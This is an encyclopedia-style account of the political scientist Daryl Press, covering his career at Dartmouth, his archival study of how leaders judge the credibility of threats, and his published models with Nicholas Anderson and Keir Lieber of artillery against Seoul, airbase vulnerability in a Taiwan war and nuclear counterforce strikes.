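# Daryl Press: his career and his work on coercion and nuclear strategy

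## Education, posts and advisory work

Daryl G. Press is a political scientist who studies deterrence, American foreign policy and the effect of new technology on war. He is a professor of government at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and the first faculty director of its Davidson Institute for Global Security. Most of his published work concerns what makes a military threat believable and what makes a nuclear force safe from attack.

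Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the adversary that it would lose more than it would gain. It depends on credibility, the degree to which others believe that a state will carry out a threat or promise. A nuclear state must also worry that an enemy will destroy its weapons before it can fire them. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces counterforce, and an attack on its cities, population or economy countervalue. Survivability is a nuclear force's ability to endure a first strike and still retaliate. It depends on more than numbers, since twenty missiles on submarines that nobody can find may be safer than two hundred in silos whose locations the enemy knows. Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, exists when each of two countries could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

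Press's first book, *Calculating Credibility* (2005), uses government archives to study how leaders judge the credibility of threats. He also collaborated for years with Keir Lieber, a political scientist at Georgetown University, on the survivability of nuclear arsenals. They modeled nuclear attacks and later wrote *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), about why nuclear-armed states continue to compete.

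### Career and consulting

Press earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago and his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the latter in 2001 according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Daryl Press* page. He held a fellowship at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which described him as a former fellow by the autumn of 2006. He taught at Dartmouth, left for the University of Pennsylvania, and was back at Dartmouth by the winter of 2006/07. Schwarz (2006), in *The Perils of Nuclear Primacy* in the January issue of *The Atlantic*, introduced him as a Pennsylvania professor and a consultant to the Defense Department and RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon.

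In October 2009 the student newspaper The Dartmouth described Press as coordinator of the War and Peace Studies Program at Dartmouth College's Dickey Center for International Understanding. *Lost Seoul?* (2022), NSI's notice of a talk he gave to a defense audience, indicates that he was a full professor by November 2022.

Press has continued consulting and regularly advises the Defense Department, according to Dartmouth's *Daryl Press* profile. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in the Forward Defense practice of its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, according to the council's *Daryl G. Press* page.

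### The boot camp and the Davidson Institute

Much of Press's advisory and teaching work concerns force analysis, which means calculating what would happen to each side's weapons, and to the people near them, if a war began. He co-founded a short course in nuclear force analysis with Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The call for its second session, Georgetown University and Sandia National Laboratories' *Strategic Force Analysis Boot Camp*, invited scholars and analysts of any age to Albuquerque for four days in August 2019, with preference for people early in their careers. Participants paid nothing; the organizers expected the Carnegie Corporation of New York to cover the costs.

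Lieber and Press were to organize and teach the course with three Sandia analysts. The syllabus covered the effects and targeting of nuclear weapons, missile defense, anti-satellite operations, intelligence, and command and control. Participants would then apply the material in a multi-day scenario about how a new strategic weapon would affect deterrence and a treaty negotiation. The organizers said they did not aim to promote particular answers on nuclear policy. By the sixth session, in the summer of 2025, Dartmouth's Dickey Center had replaced Georgetown as joint host, according to Sandia National Laboratories' announcement, *Strategic Force Analysis Bootcamp 2025*.

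Dartmouth announced the Davidson Institute on May 20, 2025, with $34 million in gifts. Press had led a four-year pilot for it at the Dickey Center. Jim and Julia Davidson, parents of Dartmouth students, paid for the early stages of the pilot and then made the main gift to the institute. Another 20 alumni and parents gave the rest. The institute supports faculty research, a postdoctoral fellowship, a yearly forum in Washington and an undergraduate program that includes crisis simulations. Its faculty brief officials at the National Security Council, the Pentagon, the State Department and NATO.

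Press calls the arrangement "a virtuous cycle" in which rigorous research gets scholars a hearing with policymakers, the scholars learn from those meetings as well as advising in them, and students get a better class as a result. He was speaking as a founder of the institute at its launch, and the claim would be hard to test. But the cycle has worked at least once, starting in the classroom. Press told The Dartmouth in 2009 that undergraduates' questions in his course on nuclear weapons had forced him to reexamine accepted truths about deterrence, and that this partly inspired an article he had just published with Lieber on which weapons the United States should keep.

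### Conventional war: the work with Nicholas Anderson

Press also co-founded the Seminar on Conventional Force Analysis, which promotes unclassified analysis of non-nuclear war. It appears to be the same project as the Military Force Analysis Seminar Series, which he organized with Nicholas Anderson of George Washington University, according to NSI (2024). Before helping to organize the series, Anderson was a participant in 2021–22, when Dartmouth, Georgetown and Cincinnati ran it, according to his curriculum vitae (Anderson 2024).

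The case for such a seminar is that most detailed models of possible wars come from organizations under contract to the Pentagon. Those organizations often cannot release their data, so outsiders cannot rerun the calculations or update the inputs when the facts change. In 2025, Anderson and Press published two models built from open sources. Defense audiences had already seen both. The November 2022 talk was about the Korean paper, and Anderson and Press presented an early version of the China paper, titled *No Fly Zone?*, at the Naval War College in May 2023.

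Seoul lies about 30 kilometers from North Korean territory. Officials and journalists have long treated the artillery across the border as a deterrent almost on a par with nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department once warned of 250,000 casualties in the city. *Lost Seoul?* (Anderson and Press, 2025) examines whether the guns could do that much damage.

The model simulates an attack on Seoul minute by minute. North Korean artillery fires on the city, South Korean and American artillery destroys the guns, and residents move into stairwells and shelters, so fewer people are exposed to each later shell. Anderson and Press start from 432 heavy guns and 432 rocket launchers that can reach Seoul. They subtract those deployed elsewhere or in disrepair, which leaves 162 of each for the attack.

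Anderson and Press assume that each exploding round kills 10 percent of the people within 10 meters, an area of 314 square meters. They also assume that the shells land in crowded neighborhoods with 31,862 people per square kilometer, so about ten people are within that area and one of them dies.

They ran three scenarios, each in two versions. In the "nominal" version, North Korean troops and equipment perform normally. In the "realistic" version, a quarter of the rounds are duds, crews work more slowly, and units stop fighting after losing 75 percent of their strength. The dud rate comes from North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island in 2010. The last column gives the range that held 90 percent of the results from 10,000 runs in which they varied 35 inputs at once.

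| Scenario | Deaths in Seoul, nominal | Deaths, realistic | 90 percent range, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack by the North | 4,555 | 2,961 | 551–4,728 |
| Northern attack during a crisis | 3,642 | 2,573 | 470–3,887 |
| South Korea and the US strike first | 1,085 | 697 | 107–1,372 |

Anderson and Press consider the realistic crisis the most plausible case, and most of its deaths come from the opening volley. The 162 launchers fire an average of 17 rockets each, or about 2,750 in total. If every rocket that isn't a dud kills one person, more than 2,000 people die before South Korean return fire begins at minute 10. Later volleys kill fewer people because by the second, some 35 minutes in, return fire has eliminated many of the guns and much of the population is in shelters.

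The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on a few inputs, above all the 10-meter radius. Increasing the radius by half more than doubles the deaths, to 5,788. An earlier open study, by Roger Cavazos in 2012, estimated about 30,000 deaths using an assumption equivalent to a 38-meter radius. Anderson and Press give three reasons why their figure is so much lower: the lethality of shells in a dense city, the speed of the return fire, and sheltering. But their own model yields about 37,000 deaths with a 38-meter radius, so the first reason alone can explain the whole gap. They have better evidence than Cavazos on lethality, because they examined eight historical cases, from the German bombing of Britain to the siege of Sarajevo and the 2014 fighting in Gaza, and found radii between 3 and 5.7 meters after adjusting for the size of the munitions.

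The disagreement with RAND is harder to settle because RAND's full model is not public. A 2020 RAND study estimated 6,620 to 10,680 deaths in the first hour, although its figures imply a smaller lethal radius than the one Anderson and Press chose. The difference must come from how many rounds land, where they land or how soon the guns stop firing.

The calculation covers only deaths, and it leaves out the towns closer to the border and the use of chemical shells, which would raise the toll significantly. Within those limits, the finding that a conventional barrage would be terrible for Seoul but would not destroy it looks solid.

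Anderson and Press find this only partly reassuring. Striking first would cut the expected deaths by 73 percent, which gives Seoul and Washington a reason to attack early in a crisis. If North Korea's artillery collapsed within an hour or so, its government would have few options left except nuclear ones.

**American airpower and China.** The second article, *Access Denied?* (Anderson and Press 2025), examines whether the United States could still fly fighters from bases in East Asia during a war over Taiwan. China would need large numbers of ships to invade or blockade the island, and ships are vulnerable to aircraft. In *Airpower and the Sino-American Contest for Military Primacy in Asia* (2025), an episode of The International Security Podcast, Press explained that modern American fighters are very hard to shoot down, so China has invested in finding and hitting them on the ground.

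The model is an Excel workbook that anyone can download. It covers 72 airfields and 30 days of fighting. Chinese aircraft patrol over and beyond Taiwan, American aircraft contest the airspace, and Chinese missiles strike the bases. One missile can scatter bomblets over an area the size of four or five soccer fields and wreck several aircraft parked in the open.

The aviation news site FlightGlobal reported the main results, which assume a force of 450 American aircraft. The United States loses up to 424 of them if it operates from six large bases. Spreading out to 15 bases lowers the figure to 330, and 24 bases to 299. Jamming the missiles' guidance and adding missile defenses can bring it down to 201. Combining 24 bases, missile defense and 300 concrete aircraft shelters reduces losses to 52. Anderson thinks the United States would more likely withdraw after a few very bad days than endure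 a month of such losses, so the totals are best read as a measure of how exposed each arrangement is.

FlightGlobal interpreted the drop from 424 to 299 as some support for the Air Force's own plan, Agile Combat Employment, and noted that Ukraine has protected its F-16s partly by landing them at different places from where they took off. Press objects to a more demanding form of dispersal. As he describes the Air Force plan, aircraft move between bases every few hours or days so that China cannot tell where they are. This requires using small, primitive airfields as well as good ones, and when he and Anderson modeled it, losses stayed level or rose.

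The hopping also works only if China cannot watch it, so in a crisis American leaders would be under pressure to blind Chinese satellites and radars before a war began. As in the Korean case, the force is so vulnerable on the ground that one side has a reason to move first.

Shelters ease that pressure because China must hit each one precisely. Press estimates that with decent jamming, China would need seven or eight missiles on average to destroy one shelter, while a good shelter and a good missile cost roughly the same. Even if the shelter cost twice as much, China would spend more than three times as much as the United States. Anderson suspects that the Air Force has held back because it is hard to persuade Congress to fund concrete on foreign soil and because shelters compete with new aircraft for money, though he calls this speculation.

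Anderson and Press varied 36 inputs one at a time, then ran the model a thousand times with the inputs changing together, and the results held up fairly well. The number and accuracy of Chinese missiles and the quality of American missile defenses made the most difference, and all of these are hard to know in advance. Losing the aircraft would not by itself decide the war. In the most pessimistic scenario of a 2022 war game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, the United States lost 700 to 800 aircraft. Yet the center concluded from its series of three games that the country could still win, though with very heavy losses. Anderson and Press call the overall outcome uncertain.

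They leave Washington three options: harden the bases, rely more on submarines and long-range bombers, or scale back its commitments in Asia. Press, speaking only for himself on the podcast, said that managing China's rise was generally a proper mission for the United States, but far harder than most civilian policymakers had grasped. He noted that China's economy is roughly the size of America's, while the Soviet Union's never reached half that size. The same year, he and Jennifer Lind wrote "Strategies of Prioritization: American Foreign Policy After Primacy," a *Foreign Affairs* essay on what the United States should do with less of an advantage.

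## Calculating Credibility: archives on how leaders judge threats

American officials have long feared that if their country backs down in one crisis, nobody will believe its threats in the next. President Harry Truman defended intervening in Korea in 1950 by saying that doing nothing "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere." The economist Thomas Schelling turned this fear into a theory in the 1960s. He argued that a country's commitments depend on one another, so the United States had been right to fight in Korea to save face, even though it lost thirty thousand lives. Brands, Edelman and Mahnken quote Schelling in their think-tank report *Credibility Matters* and observe that American governments since the Second World War have generally acted as though he was right.

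In his 2001 dissertation, *What causes credibility?*, Press tested the belief that leaders judge an enemy's threat by whether that enemy kept earlier commitments. He later extended the test in *Calculating Credibility*, which calls this belief past actions theory. Press's alternative, current calculus theory, holds that leaders ask whether the enemy now has the power to carry out this particular threat and enough at stake to want to.

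Past actions theory predicts that if the Soviet leader threatened to close the roads to West Berlin, officials meeting in Washington would discuss what he did after his last threat. Current calculus theory predicts that they would instead discuss the Soviet forces around the city and what he would gain or lose by using them.

### What counts as evidence

The dissertation covers American and British assessments of the Soviet Union in the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The book adds German assessments of Britain and France in 1938 and 1939, which Press also discussed in an article for the journal *International Security*.

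In each case Press checked whether a country's credibility rose or fell as each theory predicted, and he read the reasons officials gave. He counted remarks that the enemy had bluffed before as evidence for past actions theory, and remarks about troop numbers or the stakes as evidence for current calculus theory. He also accepted that a leader using an enemy's record to estimate its power or interests would be evidence that reputation matters.

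HuffPost describes Press's sources as official transcripts and declassified memos, as opposed to public statements made to persuade. Truman's line about Korea shows why the difference matters, since a president who needs support for a war has reason to invoke the country's reputation whatever he privately expects the enemy to do. Minutes of a closed meeting are better evidence but still imperfect, because officials also try to persuade their colleagues and rarely state what everyone present assumes.

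### Germany and the appeasement crises

The 1930s should be a strong case for past actions theory. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals why he did not fear British and French threats over Poland: "Our enemies are worms. I saw them at Munich."

Press (2004) argues in *The Credibility of Power* that this famous remark gives the wrong impression of how German leaders reasoned. In his account, they judged threats by relative military strength, taking Allied threats seriously while Britain and France had the advantage and no longer doing so once Germany had it. Even in the August speech, according to the surviving notes, Hitler talked a good deal about power. He told the generals that Britain had barely begun to rearm, that a blockade would fail because Germany could draw supplies from the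 east, and that he considered a French attack from the Maginot Line impossible.

This is still the least decisive of the three cases. On Press's account, the balance moved against the Allies while they were making concessions, so both theories predict that the Germans would take them less seriously. Only the reasons the Germans gave can distinguish the theories, and in the best-known document Hitler gave reasons that fit each theory.

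### Berlin, 1958 to 1961

Berlin is a better test because the two theories predict opposite trends. The western half of the city was an enclave inside East Germany, and the American, British and French garrisons depended on routes through communist territory. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave. Otherwise he would hand control of the routes to East Germany, whose government the West did not recognize. He had a current grievance. George and Smoke (1974) point out in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959* that NATO was about to install nuclear-armed missiles on German soil for the first time.

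The six-month deadline passed in May 1959, while the foreign ministers were negotiating in Geneva, and Khrushchev did nothing. When he met President John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, he set a new deadline for the end of that year. In August East Germany built the Berlin Wall, which stopped its own citizens from leaving but left the Western garrisons and their routes in place. Khrushchev dropped the second deadline in October.

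If past actions theory were right, each lapse should have cost him some credibility, and by 1961 American and British officials should have been shrugging off his threats. Press found the reverse. Soviet credibility grew from 1958 to 1962, and officials assessing a new threat did not go back over the old ones. They asked whether Khrushchev could do what he threatened and whether doing it would serve him. Current calculus theory can explain the rise, because the Soviet Union was building up its missile forces throughout the period. (Press later reused the book's evidence on American nuclear plans in his work with Lieber.)

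Wong (2023) examined why Kennedy announced a large military buildup over Berlin in July 1961, when the United States was militarily superior and many Western leaders thought the Soviet threat overblown. Wong argues that Kennedy, his advisers, the press and the allies all feared that the president looked irresolute. If Wong is right, belief in Khrushchev's threats was less uniform than Press's summary suggests, and the buildup is poor evidence that Kennedy believed them. Officials' private statements about Soviet intentions are more useful evidence of what they believed than their actions in response.

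### Cuba, 1962

A year after the second Berlin deadline lapsed, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of the officials who met to decide on a response had watched Khrushchev back down over Berlin. Under past actions theory, they should have expected him to back down again.

Senior American officials were convinced that forceful action against Cuba would bring an immediate Soviet attack on Berlin. According to The New York Review of Books, Kennedy's advisers feared that an air strike on the missile sites would lead Moscow to retaliate where it had the military advantage, most obviously in Berlin. They were reasoning from the current balance of power, as Press's theory predicts.

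But Khrushchev's record may have shaped that reasoning differently. In a document quoted by H-Diplo, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador in Moscow who advised Kennedy during the crisis, later explained that Washington had thought the missiles "probably primarily geared to showdown on Berlin." Khrushchev had been pressing the West over Berlin for four years. He had not carried out his threats, but repeating them had shown how much he wanted the city. An official who expected him to strike there in 1962 could have been drawing on that history without mentioning a missed deadline.

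### Leaders' own reputations, and what Press advises

The officials who ignored Khrushchev's record worried constantly about their own. During the Cuban crisis, Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned that if the United States could not face up to the threat, the Soviets would think they had succeeded in intimidating it. In the book, Press points out that leaders are inconsistent in this respect, taking care to keep their commitments because they assume the enemy will judge them by their past behavior, even though they do not judge the enemy that way.

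Press therefore has to explain why so many experienced people would be wrong about how their opponents think. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* offers two possible reasons. Leaders may overestimate their opponents' aggression and expect them to exploit any sign of wavering, or leaders may be protecting themselves from hard-liners at home who would accuse them of weakness. Wong's account of 1961 fits the domestic explanation fairly well, but neither explanation shows that the leaders were mistaken.

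Press concludes that countries should not fight to build a reputation. In a passage that Dartmouth reproduces, he writes that countries that have done so "have wasted vast sums of money and, much worse, thousands of lives." He applied this advice to Syria in May 2013.

Reports of chemical attacks had raised the question of whether President Barack Obama had to enforce his "red line" against them. Dartmouth's *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013) summarizes an article in which Press and Jennifer Lind, a Dartmouth colleague, argued that American credibility elsewhere did not depend on intervening. They wrote that to judge whether the United States would defend South Korea, Kim Jong Un would look at an alliance more than six decades old and at growing American interest in East Asia.

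### The critics

Harvey and Mitton (2016) argue in *Fighting for Credibility* that Press refuted a theory nobody holds, because no prominent deterrence theorist ever claimed that past behavior alone determines credibility. This criticism is only partly fair, given what Schelling wrote about Korea and how American governments have behaved.

The objection to Press's choice of cases is harder to answer. He studied a handful of crises between great powers, which watch each other's forces closely and know roughly what the other side cares about. A small state facing the United States may have little idea how much Washington cares about a distant civil war, and American conduct in similar conflicts may be its best clue.

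Harvey and Mitton look at Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. In late 1998 an American envoy warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, of massive bombing over Kosovo, and Milosevic replied that he was sure it would be "very polite." By then NATO had spent years issuing ultimatums and had let many of them lapse. They argue that in 2003 Saddam Hussein expected air strikes but no invasion, as in 1998, or at worst an invasion that stopped short of Baghdad, as in 1991. To show that Hussein believed Americans could not bear casualties, they cite records of his own remarks, the kind of evidence Press asks for. They infer much of the rest from what the leaders did.

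They also count Syria as a success for reputation, because Bashar al-Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons after Obama threatened to strike. Current calculus theory explains that agreement just as well, since American warships were offshore. The success was also temporary, as Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, who made their case to general readers in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, think that Press looked for the wrong evidence. In their view, when a country backs down, other countries conclude that it cares little about the issue or finds fighting too damaging. That conclusion becomes part of their estimate of its interests, and by the time a crisis begins, leaders can rely on the estimate without mentioning where it came from. Press accepted in principle that past behavior could matter in this way, but he mostly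 searched for direct references to past crises.

Their example is the Falkland Islands. Before Argentina invaded in 1982, its foreign minister inferred from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over a colonial possession rather than fight for it. After the invasion began, Argentine officials said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to go to war. A historian who read just the records of the crisis would miss the earlier reasoning and conclude that the case confirmed current calculus theory.

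### Statistics and experiments

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea in 2015 on 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. They scored a country as having a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and gradually reduced that score to zero over ten years. They measured how often other countries started new disputes with it, controlling for military capabilities, alliances, distance and how many disputes it usually got into.

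A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in a decade. The increase was still about 60 percent when challenges from the state it had yielded to were excluded, so other states seem to draw lessons too. Backing down over territory raised the chance of a new territorial challenge more than fifteenfold, but backing down over other matters had no statistically significant effect on territorial challenges. This result counts against Schelling's idea that all commitments are interdependent.

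These are increases in a small risk, since the data contain only about a dozen incidents a year worldwide. The study also cannot show what anyone was thinking. A country that gives way over a border may face another challenge because the concession left it weaker, which would fit Press's theory. But the effect on onlookers is hard to explain without reputation.

Danielle Lupton studied the same period as Press, but from the Soviet side. Her dissertation, *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve* (2014), combines survey experiments, a historical case study, and a statistical analysis of how a leader's response to one crisis affects the risk of becoming a target in another. She found that leaders earn reputations separate from those of their countries. Her 2020 book examines how Khrushchev judged Eisenhower and Kennedy. Brands and colleagues cite her research for the claim that Kennedy's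 weak showing at the Bay of Pigs encouraged Khrushchev to bully him in Vienna, and that Kennedy's conduct in Vienna and over the Berlin Wall influenced Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba.

If that is right, reputation helped cause one of the crises in which Press found that it did not matter. Both findings can be true, because Khrushchev was deciding whether to start a confrontation, while Kennedy's advisers were deciding what to believe during one. Press qualifies his claim about credibility with the words "at least during crises," in a passage quoted by the international relations blog Duck of Minerva.

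Most specialists now accept that reputations exist. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler described recent books as a step toward consensus on the importance of reputations, though Yarhi-Milo had taken a side in the debate. They added that the field still could not fully explain how leaders draw conclusions from each other's behavior. More recently, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's choices at home can matter perhaps as much as past foreign policy. Press appears not to have published a reply to the later studies.

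Press's cases do not fully support his advice, because backing down may lead to a challenge that would not otherwise have come. Still, his critics Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say that backing down is sometimes right, and two other critics, Harvey and Mitton, agree with him that fighting solely to maintain a reputation for resolve is foolish.

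## Models of nuclear attack: how Press and Lieber came to study technology and survivability

In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), Lieber and Press argued that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia or China by striking first. They called this ability nuclear primacy, and the United States had last held it in the 1950s and early 1960s, before the Soviet Union built a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. Lieber and Press thought the decay of Russia's forces and the steady improvement of American weapons were bringing it back.

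### How the collaboration began

Press and Lieber had started gathering data about two years earlier, according to *Professor stirs nuclear discussion* in The Observer, the student newspaper at Notre Dame, where Lieber then taught. Press told the paper that he wanted to open up debate about American nuclear policy.

Cornell University Press published a book by each of them in 2005. Press's was *Calculating Credibility*. Lieber's was *War and the Engineers*, a study of technology and war with the subtitle *The Primacy of Politics over Technology*. Both books turn up in the footnotes of the reply that Lieber and Press wrote to their critics, which appeared with the critics' letters in Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*

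The reply describes the American war plans of the 1950s, which called for an enormous nuclear attack on the whole communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe looked imminent. Lieber and Press write that American leaders abandoned this strategy only when they expected part of the Soviet force to survive and destroy several American cities, and they cite *Calculating Credibility* in a footnote. Press had therefore already studied a government that had nuclear primacy and was losing it. The footnote links the two projects but doesn't show that one led to the other. Neither man appears to have explained how they came to work together, or whether the archives gave Press the idea of modeling an attack.

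### The 2006 model

In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Lieber and Press used a simple nuclear exchange model, assigning one country's warheads to the other's weapons and calculating what would survive. They chose Russia as the target because it was the hardest case. Lieber told The Observer that he considered a war with Russia highly implausible.

The scenario is a surprise attack in peacetime, with Russia's missile submarines in port, its bombers at two bases and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. Lieber and Press gave evidence that this was close to the normal state of Russia's forces. Russian missile submarines were making about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, and Russia's radar network had a gap facing the Pacific.

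In their model, Press and Lieber aimed the most accurate American weapons at the hardest targets, and the fastest-arriving ones at the forces that could react most quickly. They also assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, so that Russia's leaders would have almost no warning. The modeled attack used 2,890 weapons against 799 targets, an average of between three and four per target.

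In Lieber and Press's model, an American strike had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. This result held when they made American weapons 20 percent less accurate, when they made them only 70 percent reliable, and when they made Russian silos 50 percent harder. But they didn't vary the most important assumption in these tests, that Russia's forces are at their bases and don't launch before they are hit. Lieber and Press wrote that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail.

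Press and Lieber considered China far more exposed. Its entire intercontinental force was 18 missiles in fixed positions, with warheads in storage and fuel tanks empty. Fueling took about two hours, so they judged that an American strike could succeed even if China had put its forces on alert.

### Why accuracy matters so much

Analysts estimate a warhead's chance of destroying a silo with a textbook formula:

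kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²)

The lethal radius is how close the warhead must explode to destroy the target. Half of all warheads land within the circular error probable, or median miss distance.

A hypothetical warhead with a lethal radius of 200 meters and a median miss distance of 200 meters has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo. If better guidance cuts the miss distance to 100 meters, the ratio of lethal radius to miss distance becomes 2, its square is 4, and the chance rises to 94 percent. Getting the same gain with the original guidance would require a warhead eight times as powerful, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield.

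Missiles also malfunction. If one in five fails, the two chances drop to 40 and 75 percent. If an attacker then fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, the less accurate missile leaves 72 silos standing on average, and the more accurate one leaves about 12. A dozen surviving missiles could still destroy a dozen cities. A third accurate warhead for each silo would reduce the number of surviving silos to about three.

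### The critics of 2006

The articles caused an uproar in Russia. Safranchuk's *Beyond MAD* (2006) described the criticism there as sharp and widespread, and noted that Russian commentators also speculated about why the piece had appeared. President Vladimir Putin vowed to increase defense spending. Lieber and Press had expected Washington to deny that it was seeking such an advantage, but *The Observer* reported no denial. *Foreign Affairs* ran an exchange in its September/October issue on whether the United States had primacy or wanted it. The participants included Peter Flory of the Pentagon and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces.

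In *Open to question*, Podvig (2006) disputed Lieber and Press's account of Russian decay. They had pointed out that Russia had 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union in its last days. Podvig replied that the American force had also shrunk by half. They had written that failed tests were delaying Russia's new Topol-M missile, but only one of its 15 flight tests had failed. He also questioned the assumption that no mobile missiles were ever on patrol, and he called an attack without warning "simply impossible," because missiles fired from the Pacific could not reach all the necessary targets.

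Lieber and Press answered that experts had told them of periods when no mobile missiles seemed to be on patrol. They argued that American planners could use submarines in the Pacific against eastern Russia, and stealth bombers and cruise missiles against western Russia. They also pointed out that Podvig's own draft research had reached a similar conclusion about how vulnerable Russia's peacetime force was. Podvig's corrections weaken the account of steady decay more than they weaken the model, which requires only one day when all the weapons are at their bases. However, a single submarine at sea that day would be enough to change the model's result.

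James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School, one of the critics in Lantis and colleagues, thought such a day would never coincide with a reason to attack. In calm times, American leaders would have no motive for such a reckless gamble. In a crisis they might, but by then Russia would have sent submarines to sea and moved its mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Wirtz added that by assuming Russia could not launch in time, Lieber and Press had taken a successful American first strike for granted from the start.

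They replied that great powers don't usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, and that Russia, which Germany had caught unprepared in June 1941, was especially unlikely to do so. They also doubted that dispersal would always work, because Russian crews were losing the skill to evade pursuers while the United States was getting better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles.

Wirtz had asked whether the United States would attack, but Lieber and Press's reply explained why Russia would worry. The two sides hardly disagree about the likelihood of a surprise attack in peacetime. Lieber and Press were concerned about a crisis, above all one with China, in which a vulnerable country rushes to ready its missiles and its opponent takes this as preparation to fire.

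Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp doubted that Russia or China would worry much. He believed that both countries trusted the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, and that a single accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter an attack. Lieber and Press replied that no one had measured how strongly the taboo restrains leaders, and that frightened countries break taboos, as the United States did when it used torture after September 2001.

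Press and Lieber disputed Sauer's view that one weapon is enough to deter an attack. They listed governments that had risked far more than a city, starting with Germany in 1914. The world wars are weak evidence, because the leaders who started them mostly did not foresee the losses. The plans of the 1950s are better evidence, because American leaders knew that a few Soviet bombs might get through and kept the strategy anyway, though they never had to carry it out.

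Sauer also disagreed with Lieber and Press about why the American arsenal kept improving. He thought weapons laboratories and mid-level officials were protecting their programs after the Cold War, while Lieber and Press saw a deliberate search for primacy. Their best evidence was a new fuse for the W76, the most common warhead on American submarines. The fuse would let about a thousand more warheads explode at ground level, where they are most useful against silos. The United States already had more than a thousand warheads that could attack bunkers and caves, so the threat from terrorists and small hostile states could not explain the upgrade. This evidence shows what the fuse was useful for, but a laboratory trying to protect its programs might have proposed the same one.

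Jeffrey Lantis of the College of Wooster asked how useful primacy was, given that it had not stopped Iran or North Korea from pursuing nuclear programs. Lieber and Press said primacy would matter only when the stakes were very high, and credited it with forcing Khrushchev to back down over Berlin between 1958 and 1961. This is in slight tension with *Calculating Credibility*, which describes American officials taking Soviet threats more and more seriously over those years. The two accounts are compatible if the United States was still ahead but losing its lead.

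As coauthors, Press and Lieber declined to say whether the benefits of primacy outweighed the risks. Speaking for himself in the spring of 2006, Press said that he favored a more restrained foreign policy, and that the risks probably outweighed the benefits for a country with such a policy.

### The 2017 article: accuracy against hardening

The 2006 argument depended partly on Russian neglect, which Moscow could reverse. In "The New Era of Counterforce," Lieber and Press (2017) argued more broadly that the computer revolution was making nuclear forces everywhere easier to destroy. Countries protect their weapons by hardening them (in reinforced silos, for example), hiding them, and having many of them. Better accuracy makes hardening less effective, better sensors make weapons harder to hide, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer targets.

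To assess hardening, Press and Lieber compared American missiles of 1985 with those of 2017, using a silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. A warhead from a land-based Minuteman III had about a 54 percent chance of destroying the silo in 1985 and a 74 percent chance in 2017. The warhead was the same, but better guidance had reduced the median miss distance from 183 meters to 120. The chance for the best submarine-launched warhead rose from 9 percent to 80 percent, so submarines that could once destroy only cities and other soft targets could now attack silos.

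*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's International Security policy brief on the article, puts the submarine figure at about 90 percent. The difference probably comes from the assumed reliability of the missiles. Analysts have traditionally assumed that 80 percent of missiles work, while Lieber and Press think the true figure is above 90 percent. If a warhead almost never misses, its success rate is about the same as its missile's reliability.

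Accuracy also eases a problem strategists call fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Warheads must arrive at least three to five seconds apart to avoid each other's blast. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that can destroy anything flying into it, and the dust takes about 20 minutes to settle. For decades this limited an attacker to two useful warheads per silo, because even if the first exploded too far away to destroy the silo, its dust protected the silo from a third.

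A missile that breaks down doesn't explode near the target, so it raises no dust there to interfere with later warheads. If warheads either hit or fail to arrive, an attacker can therefore aim a third at the same target. Lieber and Press also considered rapid retargeting, in which crews detect a failed launch and assign its target to a spare missile. They included a newer fuse that adjusts the height of the explosion when a warhead is about to land long or short. They estimated that it roughly tripled the number of submarine warheads useful against hard targets.

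They applied these improvements to two imaginary target sets, 100 shelters for mobile missiles and 200 silos:

| Attack | Shelters surviving, of 100 | Silos surviving, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 Minuteman III, two warheads per target | 8 | 42 |
| Trident II with W88 warheads, two per target, retargeting after failed launches | 0 | 0 |
| Trident II with W88 warheads, three per target, no retargeting | 0 | 0 |
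| Trident II with smaller W76 warheads and the new fuse, two per target | 0 | 1 |

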